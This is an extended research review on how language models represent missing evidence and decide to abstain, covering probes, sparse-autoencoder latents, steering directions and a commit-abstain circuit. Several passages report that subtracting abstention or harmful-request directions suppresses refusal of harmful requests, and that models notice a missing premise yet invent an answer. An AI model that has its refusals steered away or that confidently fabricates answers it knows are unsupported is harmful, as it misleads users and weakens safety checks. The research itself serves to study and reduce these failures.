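*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Each direction is called a latent, and many respond to a single recognisable thing each.

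The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs, without giving them a passage to read. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. The researchers then looked for latents that were active on the last token of known names but not of unknown ones, or the reverse. The best latents were in the middle layers and distinguished known from unknown names in all four categories. One latent for known names was active on "Michael Jordan", and one for unknown names was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

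These latents affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name latent in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, it declined to answer almost every question. When they strengthened the known-name latent, it invented facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Part of the mechanism is that the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attend to it less when the unknown-name latent is strong. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

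*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises a related 2025 finding by Lindsey and colleagues. The model they studied declines to answer by default, and features for known names suppress this refusal. If those features activate by mistake, the model makes up an answer.

A language model can't detect a gap in a passage this way, because its hidden state at a token depends only on the text up to that token. The birth passage and the university passage both begin with "Meitner", so if the passage comes first in the prompt, the hidden state at that word is the same for both. A latent that recognises her name there can't distinguish the two passages. The model can only represent the gap later, after it has processed both the question and what the passage says about her.

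The two signals can also differ, as when a passage about a famous person leaves out the answer or a report about an invented company contains it. Lavi and colleagues' direction worked on RepLiQA, whose documents are of the second kind.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a latent that makes it harder to separate a signal about the evidence from one about what the model knows. They searched an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model for latents whose activation at the end of the prompt differed between right and wrong answers, using only questions the model had answered. The best one predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same latent is active where information is unavailable, such as in a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. A probe for insufficient evidence could therefore pick up this latent either because the text reports missing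 information or because the model is about to answer wrongly.

### What models do as the text is taken away

Models respond to missing text in several ways, and the differences can tell us what a probe has detected. Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, gave GPT-4o-mini questions from SQuAD with the whole paragraph, with the first half, 30% or 10% of it, and with none of it. The model answered each version ten times. Van Buuren measured how spread out the answers were by their entropy,

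H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of samples that give answer k. If all ten answers agree, H is zero.

Of 400 questions, each from a different paragraph, 54 were memorised, meaning that the model gave the same correct answer with or without the paragraph. For example, it named the Denver Broncos as the team that represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50 in both cases. Another 41 were biased, meaning that the model answered correctly with the paragraph but consistently gave the same wrong answer without it. When asked what AFC stands for, it answered "American Football Conference" with the paragraph and "Asian Football Confederation" without it. Another 175 were uncertain. When asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50 without the paragraph, the model gave answers including "Legacy Game" and "Celebration of Champions", but the correct answer was "Golden anniversary". The remaining 130 fitted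 none of these patterns.

Van Buuren measured only the answers, but the three regimes lead to different predictions about hidden states. The table shows what to expect from three possible signals when the paragraph is absent.

| Regime | Questions | A signal for missing evidence | A signal for a coming error | A signal for hesitation between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 54 | High | Low | Low |
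| Biased | 41 | High | High | Low |
| Uncertain | 175 | High | Mostly high | High |

All three signals are high in the uncertain regime, which is by far the largest. Only the memorised questions clearly distinguish missing evidence from an upcoming error, and they make up a fifth of the 270 questions that fit a regime.

The biased questions also show that a model's apparent confidence is a poor measure of its evidence. In a subset of 148 questions chosen because the answer depended on the paragraph, accuracy without the paragraph was 5%, but the most common answer still made up 52% of the samples. Entropy did better. With half the paragraph, it explained 24% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 19% for the share of the most common answer. However, entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, just as it is when the model repeats a memorised answer.

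### Holding the question fixed

In *Binary Context Sufficiency in Hidden States*, Uyar ran the most direct test so far of whether the signal is about the evidence, keeping each question the same and changing only the accompanying paragraphs.

The questions are HotpotQA "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph identifies something that another paragraph describes. Uyar made four contexts for each question, with four paragraphs in each:

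- both supporting paragraphs, with easy distractors (sufficient)
- both supporting paragraphs, with harder distractors (sufficient but noisy)
- one supporting paragraph, with a distractor in place of the other (missing)
- one supporting paragraph, with a similar-looking near miss in place of the other (misleading)

The last two count as insufficient, and neither may contain the correct answer anywhere in its titles or text.

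Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received the question and the four paragraphs, with an instruction to write two short reasoning steps. Uyar recorded its hidden states at the end of the prompt and at the end of each step, and trained a linear probe to separate sufficient from insufficient contexts. Filtering left 2,006 questions, including 388 for testing. The main score covers only the test questions that the model failed to answer correctly without the paragraphs.

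For comparison, Uyar used a classifier based on word overlap, the model's judgement of whether the context was sufficient, the probability of its final answer, and a probe trained to predict whether that answer would be correct. The table gives the AUROC of each method for separating sufficient from insufficient contexts.

| Method | All questions failed closed-book | Correct answers only | Wrong answers only |
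|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.958 | 0.979 | 0.956 |
| Probe after the second step | 0.952 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Word overlap | 0.815 | – | – |
| Probe for correctness | 0.809 | 0.768 | 0.769 |
| The model's own judgement | 0.735 | – | – |
| Probability of the answer | 0.592 | – | – |
| Judgement from the question alone | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

As the last row shows, a score that depends only on the question can't separate sufficient from insufficient context, because every question appears twice with each and gets the same score all four times. This rules out explanations based only on the topic's familiarity, the question's difficulty, or whether the model already knows the answer.

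That leaves the possibility that the probe predicts errors. The model is more likely to be right with sufficient context, but it also gave 368 wrong answers with sufficient context and 87 right answers with insufficient context. Uyar argues that a probe that only predicted correctness would fail once correctness was held constant, and that this one doesn't.

The argument is a little too strong, because the correctness probe also separates sufficient from insufficient contexts, with an AUROC of about 0.77 both in the set where all the answers are correct and in the set where all are wrong. A correctness probe presumably picks up degrees of reliability, and a correct answer read from a paragraph is more reliable than a lucky guess. So 0.77 is a fairer baseline than 0.5. The sufficiency probe exceeds it by about 0.2 on both sets, which is still a large margin.

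The probe at the end of the prompt did at least as well as the one after two steps of reasoning, so the signal was present before the model wrote anything. Removing the paragraphs' titles lowered the probe's score after the second step only from 0.952 to 0.936, while the word-overlap score fell from 0.815 to 0.762, so the probe wasn't just matching names in the titles to names in the question.

### What the fixed-question test leaves open

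The biggest gap in Uyar's test comes from the closed-book screening, which removes the questions the model could answer from memory. Those are the questions where the evidence can be missing while the model still has an answer. In the Meitner example, the screening would keep the question for the small model and remove it for the large one. For the questions that remain, having no support in the passage is nearly the same as the model having no answer from any source, so the probe could be detecting either.

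The 87 correct answers with insufficient context help a little to separate these two possibilities. But the model may have produced them by guessing, by combining the one remaining paragraph with information from its training, or because the closed-book test failed to detect that it could already answer the question. The sample is also small, since the AUROC of 0.979 on correct answers depends on at most 87 insufficient cases.

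Uyar's rule that insufficient contexts must not contain the answer is another limitation. A context can contain the answer and still be insufficient, as with the HotpotQA question about Kurt Vonnegut's satirical novel, but the rule excludes such cases. The probe may therefore have learned whether a suitable answer is present, which is a weaker property than whether the text supports that answer.

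The signal also barely distinguishes missing evidence from misleading evidence. Uyar first set out to separate sufficient, missing and misleading contexts. After the second step, the AUROC for missing against misleading was 0.505, which is chance. At the end of the prompt it was 0.576, about the same as word overlap at 0.580. The two kinds of gap carry different risks, because a misleading paragraph contains a tempting wrong answer, and the probe can't be used to detect that one is there.

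Results were weaker with a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained to reason at length. The probe scored 0.803, compared with 0.806 for word overlap. The original prompt had failed on all seven questions that Uyar first tried, so this run used a modified format. Even then, among the test questions it had failed closed-book, the model gave only three correct answers across all the contexts. It was almost never right even when given both supporting paragraphs, so it probably wasn't using them properly, and a weak signal is unsurprising. But the result can't count as a replication, because anything the probe found could have come from word overlap.

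The experiment supports the claim that, in one model and on one dataset, the hidden states differ depending on whether the context contains the answer, and that neither the question nor the correctness of the reply explains this difference. It doesn't show that the signal stays the same when the model can already answer without the context. Uyar also didn't intervene on the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the signal.

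### Did the answer come from the text or from memory?

Other researchers have trained probes to distinguish between what a model learned in training and what it has read in its prompt. A signal specific to the evidence would be hard to explain if the model did not represent this difference internally. But most of these probes don't measure whether the evidence is sufficient.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* that a linear classifier can separate cases where the passage agrees with the model's memory from cases where the two conflict. Conflict depends on the model as well as the text. The passage that puts Meitner's birth in Graz conflicts with the large model's memory but not the small model's, and it is sufficient evidence for both. A passage that doesn't mention her birthplace is insufficient for both and conflicts with neither model's memory. A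 conflict classifier would therefore detect missing evidence poorly, though its success suggests that models compare the passage with their memory in some form.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the model relies on memory even though the supplied text contains the same information. Its experiments use Wikipedia passages from before March 2017, which the models should have partly memorised, and treat passages from after February 2018 as unseen. A passage's date or subject could also reveal which set it belongs to, so one control matches the unseen passages to the others by topic. The labels are approximate because models released in 2024 may well have trained on some of the later text.

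In *Trust or Abstain?*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used about 69,000 pairs of a question and a passage. They asked each of four models to answer every question once from memory and once from the passage, and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained two small predictors on the models' hidden states, one for whether the answer from memory would be right and one for whether the answer from the passage would be. The hidden states came from the question alone and from reasoning that the model had written with each source.

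On ConflictBank, a dataset of passages that often contradict what models know, Llama-3.1-8B answered 23.5% of questions correctly from memory and 69.4% from the passage. Using the predictors to choose between the two answers raised accuracy to 80.2%. The system chose correctly in 97% of cases where only the passage gave the right answer and 88% of cases where only memory did. It was much less reliable on Natural Questions, where the figures were 73% and 65%.

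The predictors extract something about each source, but they are trained to predict whether the answer will be correct. If the passage says Graz, the predictor for the passage should give a low score, although the passage is sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. What they predict is closer to Li and colleagues' success rate, measured separately for memory and for text. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, also set out to predict errors. They combined a direction for relying on the passage rather than on memory with directions for understanding the passage and for honesty. The combination was up to 13 points better than trained error detectors on a measure of how well a score picks out answers to discard. This is useful for catching mistakes, but reliance on a passage doesn't show that the passage is sufficient, because a model can rely fully on one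 that doesn't contain the answer.

### A shared tendency to abstain

The strongest evidence against a fully separate signal comes from steering. If missing evidence had its own mechanism, steering with a direction for another reason to abstain should have little effect on it.

Itai and colleagues compared three reasons for declining: the question is ambiguous, it asks about something the model doesn't know, or it requests something harmful. For each reason, they made pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" becomes ambiguous without "2006". "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" becomes unanswerable when an invented title replaces the real one. For harmful requests, they kept the sentence frame and replaced the action, so a tutorial on picking a lock became one on drafting a weekly meal plan.

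They computed a difference-in-means direction from 64 pairs for each reason and scaled it to length one. They then added or subtracted 16 times that direction in Qwen3-4B, one layer at a time, and counted abstentions on 128 new pairs for each reason. Adding a direction in some middle layers made the model decline more ambiguous questions, more unknown-fact questions, and more questions it should have answered. It already declined every harmful request, so that rate couldn't rise. Subtracting a direction reduced abstention for all three reasons, and random directions had no systematic effect.

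Steering with the direction for unknown facts or the one for harmful requests also affected abstention for the other two reasons. Steering with the direction for ambiguity affected abstention on unknown facts but not on harmful requests. In one example, Itai and colleagues asked the model who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, and it reasoned that it didn't recall such a character. After they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it made up an actress named Emily Lacey.

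The directions overlap much less than these effects suggest. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.163 between ambiguity and unknown facts, 0.190 between unknown facts and harm, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm. All three are well above the value of about 0.02 typical of a random direction in this model, but even the largest means that only 3.6% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

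A small overlap between two directions can still matter if the push is large. Adding 16 units of the unknown-fact direction also moves the hidden state about 3 units along the direction for harmful requests. Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects from small pushes, so this shift could explain some of the spillover between reasons even if the model represents those reasons differently.

None of their three reasons is that a passage lacks needed information. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) included that reason in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*. They computed a direction from SQuAD 2.0 and compared it with directions from unsolvable maths problems and from questions with false premises. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the cosine similarities between these directions ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. The single direction that best summarised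 all three accounted for 55–67% of their combined squared length, compared with the 33% expected if the three were perpendicular.

Adding this shared direction made the models abstain on 88–93% of trivia questions that they had previously answered, and subtracting it suppressed abstention, including the refusal of harmful requests. This direction therefore captures a fairly general tendency to decline. But the separate directions also seem to carry reasons for declining. Lim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a passage about what a computer network had installed in 1999 and asked what was installed. With the SQuAD direction added, the model replied that the text had no information about it. With the maths direction, it said the question was too vague, and with the false-premise direction, it said the question seemed to be a trick. This is only one example, but it is consistent with each direction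 combining a shared tendency to decline with a particular reason.

We can put this in simple terms. Suppose the direction for missing evidence is c + e and the direction for an unknown fact is c + k. Here c is the shared tendency to decline, while e and k are specific to each reason. If the three parts are perpendicular and e and k have the same length, the cosine similarity of the two directions is

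|c|² / (|c|² + |e|²).

A cosine of 0.19 then means that the specific part is about twice as long as the shared part. At 0.57, the highest value Lim and colleagues found, the specific part is still almost as long as the shared part. Steering with c + e would make the model decline for any reason, because it adds c, but a trained probe can detect only e. A model can therefore have both a shared tendency to decline and a distinct signal for missing evidence, and a difference-in-means direction like Lavi and colleagues' would mix the two.

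The shared part appears larger or smaller depending on how researchers choose their examples. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, also compared unknown facts with harmful requests, but found cosine similarities of 0.70–0.79 rather than 0.19. Some of the difference arises because they reported the similarity at the layer where the two directions were closest. They also kept only prompts that all six models declined and matched prompts that all six answered. Each pair therefore differs in both the model's behavior and the reason for it, so the resulting direction should contain a good deal of the decision to decline. Itai and colleagues chose their pairs by the content of the question, whether or not the model abstained.

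Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies why. The part of the signal specific to unknown facts stays close to zero through most of the network and becomes prominent only in the last few layers, where it favours words about what is currently available over words such as "illegal" and "privacy". This plausibly explains how a model words its refusal, but less plausibly how it detects the problem, because something has to trigger the commitment to decline. Their probes could already distinguish questions about unknown facts from their answerable counterparts with about 95% accuracy in the early-to-middle layers.

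Uyar's results give some reason to think that a probe can detect missing evidence separately from a decision to abstain. In the set restricted to correct answers, the model answered every time, so a decision to abstain can't explain the AUROC of 0.979. A tendency to abstain that was too weak to change the reply could still explain it. Retraining the probe after removing the shared direction from the hidden states would show how much of the signal remains.

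## If the signal is present, why does the model answer anyway?

Lavi and colleagues' direction flagged many unanswerable questions that the models still answered. Researchers have looked for the reason in the models' internals and in their training.

### How often models answer without the evidence

On SQuAD 2.0, the strongest models now rarely answer unanswerable questions. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on 10,000 of the dataset's questions. A Claude model answered 8.5% of the unanswerable ones and a Gemini model 11.3%, while three open-weight models answered 29–51% before fine-tuning. Rajpurkar and colleagues' hand check suggests that about 7% of the questions labeled unanswerable do have answers, so even a perfect model would answer some of them.

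Models do much worse on problems that look solvable but lack a necessary fact. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that leading open and closed models solved most complete problems but abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of incomplete ones.

Training a model to reason seems to make it abstain less, even though writing out a long chain of thought before replying ought to give it more chance to notice that something is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, to compare two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they came from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. Letting one of them reason for longer improved its accuracy on maths problems, but its abstention stayed the same or fell. Llama models with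 8 to 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Those models date from early 2025 or before, but newer results agree. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gives models an image and an instruction for a robot. When GPT-5.4 reasoned more, it declined fewer of the instructions it should have declined.

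A model can abstain often without being sensitive to what is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice science questions, then replaced the correct option with a wrong one. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Removing it raised abstention by an average of 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant in two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. This suggests that general caution explains much of the difference between models, although the experiment did not test missing context.

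### The decision as a sum

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

Before writing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and in these experiments it wrote the highest-scoring one. Nguyen and colleagues collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unanswerable" and "Cannot", and counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. Their commit-abstain margin for an input x, taken just before the reply begins, is

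Δ(x) = (highest logit of an answering token) − (highest logit of an abstaining token).

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

A token's logit depends linearly on the final hidden state, and so on the output of every attention head and feed-forward block. The margin therefore splits into one contribution per component, plus a term κ for constants and the input embedding:

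Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x).

Here v_k is the amount by which component k pushes the top answering token above the top abstaining one. (The split is exact only if the final rescaling of the hidden state is held fixed.)

The next table gives invented numbers for the small model from the Meitner example, as if it had only four components.

| Component | Birth passage | University passage | Difference |
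|---|---|---|---|
| Constant terms | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Attention head, layer 8 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Feed-forward block, layer 14 | +3.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Attention head, layer 24 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +2.0 |
| Feed-forward block, layer 28 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Margin | +3.5 | +1.2 | +2.3 |

With the university passage, the head in layer 24 pushes strongly towards abstaining, but the total is still positive, so the model answers "Berlin". Any threshold between 1.2 and 3.5 would separate the two passages, but the model's threshold is zero, so it answers both times.

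Real margins show the same pattern. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable inputs with an AUROC of 0.640 to 0.913, but it still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable inputs. The table shows their results averaged over the ten models.

| Dataset | What is missing | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable inputs answered | Answerable inputs declined |
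|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | Any known answer | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The answer, from the paragraph | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | A supporting paragraph | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |

KUQ contains questions on topics such as unsolved problems and future events, with no passages, so its results aren't direct evidence about missing context. On MuSiQue, the cleanest test of missing context, the models rarely answered when they shouldn't have. Their main error was declining questions that the dataset counts as answerable, although some of those refusals may be right, given the doubts about MuSiQue's labels.

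### Finding the components that matter

To find out which components drive the margin, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each component's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained only the gates, to raise the margin on answerable inputs and lower it on unanswerable ones. From that starting point they trained the gates twice more, once with added pressure towards 1 (open) and once towards 0 (closed). A gate that doesn't matter to the task follows the pressure both times. They call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open despite the pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed despite the pressure to open. Together, the two groups form the commit-abstain circuit.

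The circuit contains a median of 5.2% of a model's components. Nguyen and colleagues narrowed each model to 72–87 candidate components before training the gates, which could have made the circuit look small, but quadrupling the number of candidates in three models added at most three components to the circuit.

The names "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" are misleading. Training opens a component's gate if the component contributes more to the margin on answerable inputs than on unanswerable ones, and closes it if the component contributes less. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the label depends on this difference, not on whether the component pushes towards answering or abstaining. In the invented example, the head in layer 24 would count as commitment-promoting because its difference is +2.0, even though it is the component that pushes towards abstaining when the evidence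 is missing. The block in layer 28 would count as abstention-promoting, although it pushes towards abstaining mainly when the answer is there. In effect, commitment-promoting components widen the gap in margin between answerable and unanswerable inputs, and abstention-promoting components narrow it.

This affects how to read the paper's main finding, that commitment builds up early and abstention comes later as a correction that is often too weak. By 70% of the way through the layers, an average of more than twice as many commitment-promoting as abstention-promoting components had appeared, but the numbers were nearly equal by the end. In terms of differences between the two kinds of input, components that separate them tend to come before components that blur them, which isn't the same as a late correction.

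The running total of the contributions is better evidence for a late correction, because it doesn't depend on the labels. On unanswerable inputs, the total rises towards answering for the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually answers or abstains. When the model abstains, the total then drops sharply. When it answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% and then falls too little to prevent an answer. The model may still detect the missing evidence earlier, because the total counts only what each component adds directly to the final logits. It leaves out what a middle-layer component contributes by passing information to a later one. Lavi and colleagues' best directions were near the middle.

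### Removing and amplifying components

Removing the commitment-promoting components flipped 31.7% of all test inputs from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it might be expected to make a model abstain more. The margin's AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when Nguyen and colleagues removed the same number of random components. Removing the abstention-promoting components flipped 17.1% of inputs to answering and 7.8% to abstaining, and lowered the AUROC by only 0.03.

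These results make more sense if the first group includes the components that respond to missing evidence. The definition of answering probably also adds to the flips, because every token outside the list of 17 counts as the start of an answer, even when a damaged model is about to write nonsense.

The same problem affects the experiments in which Nguyen and colleagues multiplied a component's output by a factor α. With α up to 3, amplifying commitment-promoting components reduced the model's abstention rate on answerable inputs from 0.320 to 0.210, and amplifying abstention-promoting components reduced its answer rate on unanswerable inputs from 0.296 to 0.197. At these strengths, both groups have the effects their names suggest.

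Amplifying commitment-promoting components almost eliminated wrongful abstention at α of 10 or more, but amplifying abstention-promoting components never eliminated wrongful answers, even at α = 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention-promoting components can't guarantee abstention on their own. However, at α = 1,000 the amplified output is far larger than everything else in the hidden state, and almost any direction would then rank one of the tens of thousands of answering tokens above the 17 abstaining ones. In seven of the ten models, the rate of wrongful answers at α = 1,000 was within half a percentage point of the rate without amplification, which is consistent with this explanation. Amplifying random components would show how much of the asymmetry comes from how the tokens are divided.

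The push to answer can also come from outside the circuit. In one SQuAD example, the passage says that many of Labour's key figures did not return to the Scottish Parliament, and the question asks many of whose key figures did return. Ministral 3B answered, "Labour's key figures did not return." The circuit's components together contributed −5.2, in favour of abstaining, but the margin was +1.4, in favour of answering, so the rest of the model and the constant terms must have contributed +6.6.

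### Deciding from the parts instead of the sum

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small neural network to use the separate contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether to abstain. This reduced the false abstention rate from 0.320 to 0.127 and raised accuracy in deciding whether to answer from 69.2% to 81.4%. A network given the same number of components from outside the circuit reached an accuracy of only about 69%. The separate contributions therefore contain information that the model loses when it adds them up.

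Most of the improvement was on questions that come with no passage. Accuracy rose by 21.6 percentage points on KUQ, 8.0 on SQuAD and 7.0 on MuSiQue. Simply moving the threshold on the margin might achieve as much on MuSiQue. If the margins of answerable and unanswerable inputs are normally distributed with equal spread, and each kind makes up half the test, the best threshold gives an accuracy of

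Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For MuSiQue's average AUROC of 0.86 this is about 78%, and the trained network scored 77.4%. For KUQ the formula gives about 72%, far below the network's 92.3%.

When the network decided whether to answer, Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of the answerable MuSiQue questions instead of 22%, but judging from its published precision, it also answered about 26% of the unanswerable ones, up from 1%. When context is missing, these models' errors may depend more on where the threshold lies than on information lost in the sum.

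### Training that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that models lean towards answering because developers choose and tune them by their scores on tests, most of which give no credit for abstaining.

Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of guessing "Vienna" from the university passage. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. A model that is graded this way should always guess. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right is worth

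p − (1 − p)L,

which is better than abstaining only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, so it should decline here.

Kalai and colleagues surveyed popular benchmarks and found that the vast majority mark answers only as right or wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. When Kalai and colleagues told four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, how many points they would get for abstaining, the models abstained more as the reward rose. They were still overconfident, and when the stakes were high, all four would have scored better by always abstaining.

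SimpleQA tests memory, and another part of the argument applies only to memory. That part derives a minimum rate of made-up answers after the first stage of training from the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. Whether a passage is missing information doesn't depend on how often a fact appeared in training. The argument about scoring applies both to answering from memory and to answering from a passage, since a guess from an inadequate passage might also be right.

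Comparing models before and after training tests this explanation more directly. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the copies of Tülu 3 that its developers released after each stage of training. The first stage, in which the model imitates example responses, improved abstention on most kinds of unanswerable question but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context. The researchers suggest this drop occurred because the training examples contained too few such questions. The last stage, which rewards verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention overall.

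Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on complete problems only, rewarding correct final answers. Accuracy on a set of school maths problems rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but the model's score on problems with a missing premise fell from 22.8 to 8.7. Asking for the missing fact earns the most credit on this measure, giving an answer that depends on the unknown quantity earns less, and abstaining earns less still. When they made about 30% of the training problems incomplete and rewarded these three responses, the score rose to 51.7 and accuracy on the school problems was 91.5%. Rewarding only "I don't know" on incomplete problems raised the score almost as much, to 48.7.

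Rewards can therefore make a model more or less likely to answer when a premise is missing. But Tong and colleagues measured only the replies, so the training may have changed whether the model detects the missing premise, how it responds when it does, or both.

The circuit evidence is only a weak test of the training explanation. A reward for guessing would produce a margin that leans towards answering, but Nguyen and colleagues studied finished models, so they can't show what caused this bias. It could also come from imitating text in which questions usually get answers. And a reward for guessing doesn't explain why the same models declined 42% of the answerable questions in MuSiQue. Measuring the margin after each stage of training in a model like Tülu 3 would show which stage shifts it.

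### Noticing a missing premise and answering anyway

Reasoning models write their reasoning down, so researchers can observe some of what happens between detection and reply. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, removed information from maths problems. For example, they deleted the speed from a problem that gave a bicycle's speed in feet per minute and asked for it in inches per second. Five reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, asked for the missing information about 25% of the time, or about 50% when the prompt told them to ask if they needed to. With that prompt, on the easier of two sets of problems, models that failed to ask for a missing premise wrote 1.5 to 2.1 times as much reasoning as they did for complete problems.

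The missing information often comes up in the model's reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in reasoning models' chains of thought than in their final answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues marked the sentences that discuss missing information and found that models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning.

Gu and colleagues measured how often models recognise that information is missing without acting on it. Another language model judged whether a model had recognised this in its reasoning, and the researchers checked those judgements against human annotations. They tested two reasoning models after training them with ordinary reinforcement learning. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters recognised the gap in 77.8% of incomplete problems and abstained on 63.6%. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1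 recognised it in 64.7% and abstained on 52.7%.

So the Qwen3 model detected the gap and answered anyway in at least 14.2% of problems. Assuming it abstained only when it had detected the gap, it answered another 22.2% without detecting it. For the DeepSeek model, the figures are 12.0% and 35.3%. The written reasoning suggests that, after this training, more of the wrongful answers came from failing to detect the gap than from answering despite detecting it.

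Gu and colleagues trained models to state whether a problem is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. After this training, models almost always abstained when they recognised a gap. It therefore seems fairly easy to train models to act on the gaps they recognise.

Written reasoning may not show everything that a model has detected. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, trained probes on the hidden states of five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters as they worked on maths problems. The problems were altered versions of competition problems, some lacking key information and others with contradictory conditions or no question at all. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable, but they did so on only 17–54% of the unanswerable ones. Otherwise, they invented what was missing,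 such as a $9.99 handling charge, or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it was above 80% by the end. That is enough to show a gap between detection and abstention. If half the test problems are unanswerable, a probe that is 80% accurate must flag at least 60% of them, even if all its mistakes are on that half. The weakest model abstained on 17% of the unanswerable problems.

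However, a model may already have written that the problem lacks information by the end of its reasoning, and a probe could be reading the hidden states of those words. The steady rise in accuracy is consistent with this. But Uyar's probe did at least as well before the model had written anything.

Liu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had reasoned without end, it abstained when interrupted. When then asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often explained correctly, but this tests whether they can find a flaw after being told there is one. Their confidence in "I don't know" is more informative. It was lower when they had failed to abstain than when they had abstained, which suggests that the tendency to abstain was present but too weak to decide the reply.

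## Do vision-language models represent that an image does not show the answer?

A photograph can lack an answer in more ways than a passage can. Suppose someone asks what number a billboard displays. There may be no billboard, or it may be outside the frame or behind a bus. It may also be visible but too far away to read, in which case a sharper photograph of the same scene would answer the question. If the question is who paid for the billboard, a photograph probably won't answer it.

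*From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) labels 926 unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs by the kind of gap involved, allowing more than one label per question. The relevant detail was too small or too coarse in 52% of the questions, hidden by something in 44%, and cut off by the frame in 11%. Illegible text was a problem in 11%. What the question asked about was absent from the scene in only 10%, and 2% needed outside knowledge. These shares partly reflect the choice of questions, since 44% of the dataset asks for a count. But most of these gaps are matters of degree, whereas a text passage usually either states a fact or doesn't.

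An image can lack the object a question mentions and still be enough to answer the question. For example, a photograph of a dog on a meadow shows that the dog isn't lying on a bed, but it doesn't show what colour the bed is.

### From the image to the hidden states

In most vision-language models, an encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a small connecting network converts these into the format of token vectors, and a language model processes them together with the question. To predict made-up answers before a model writes anything, *HALP* (2026) probes the encoder's output, the language model's hidden states at the last image token, and its hidden states at the last token of the question.

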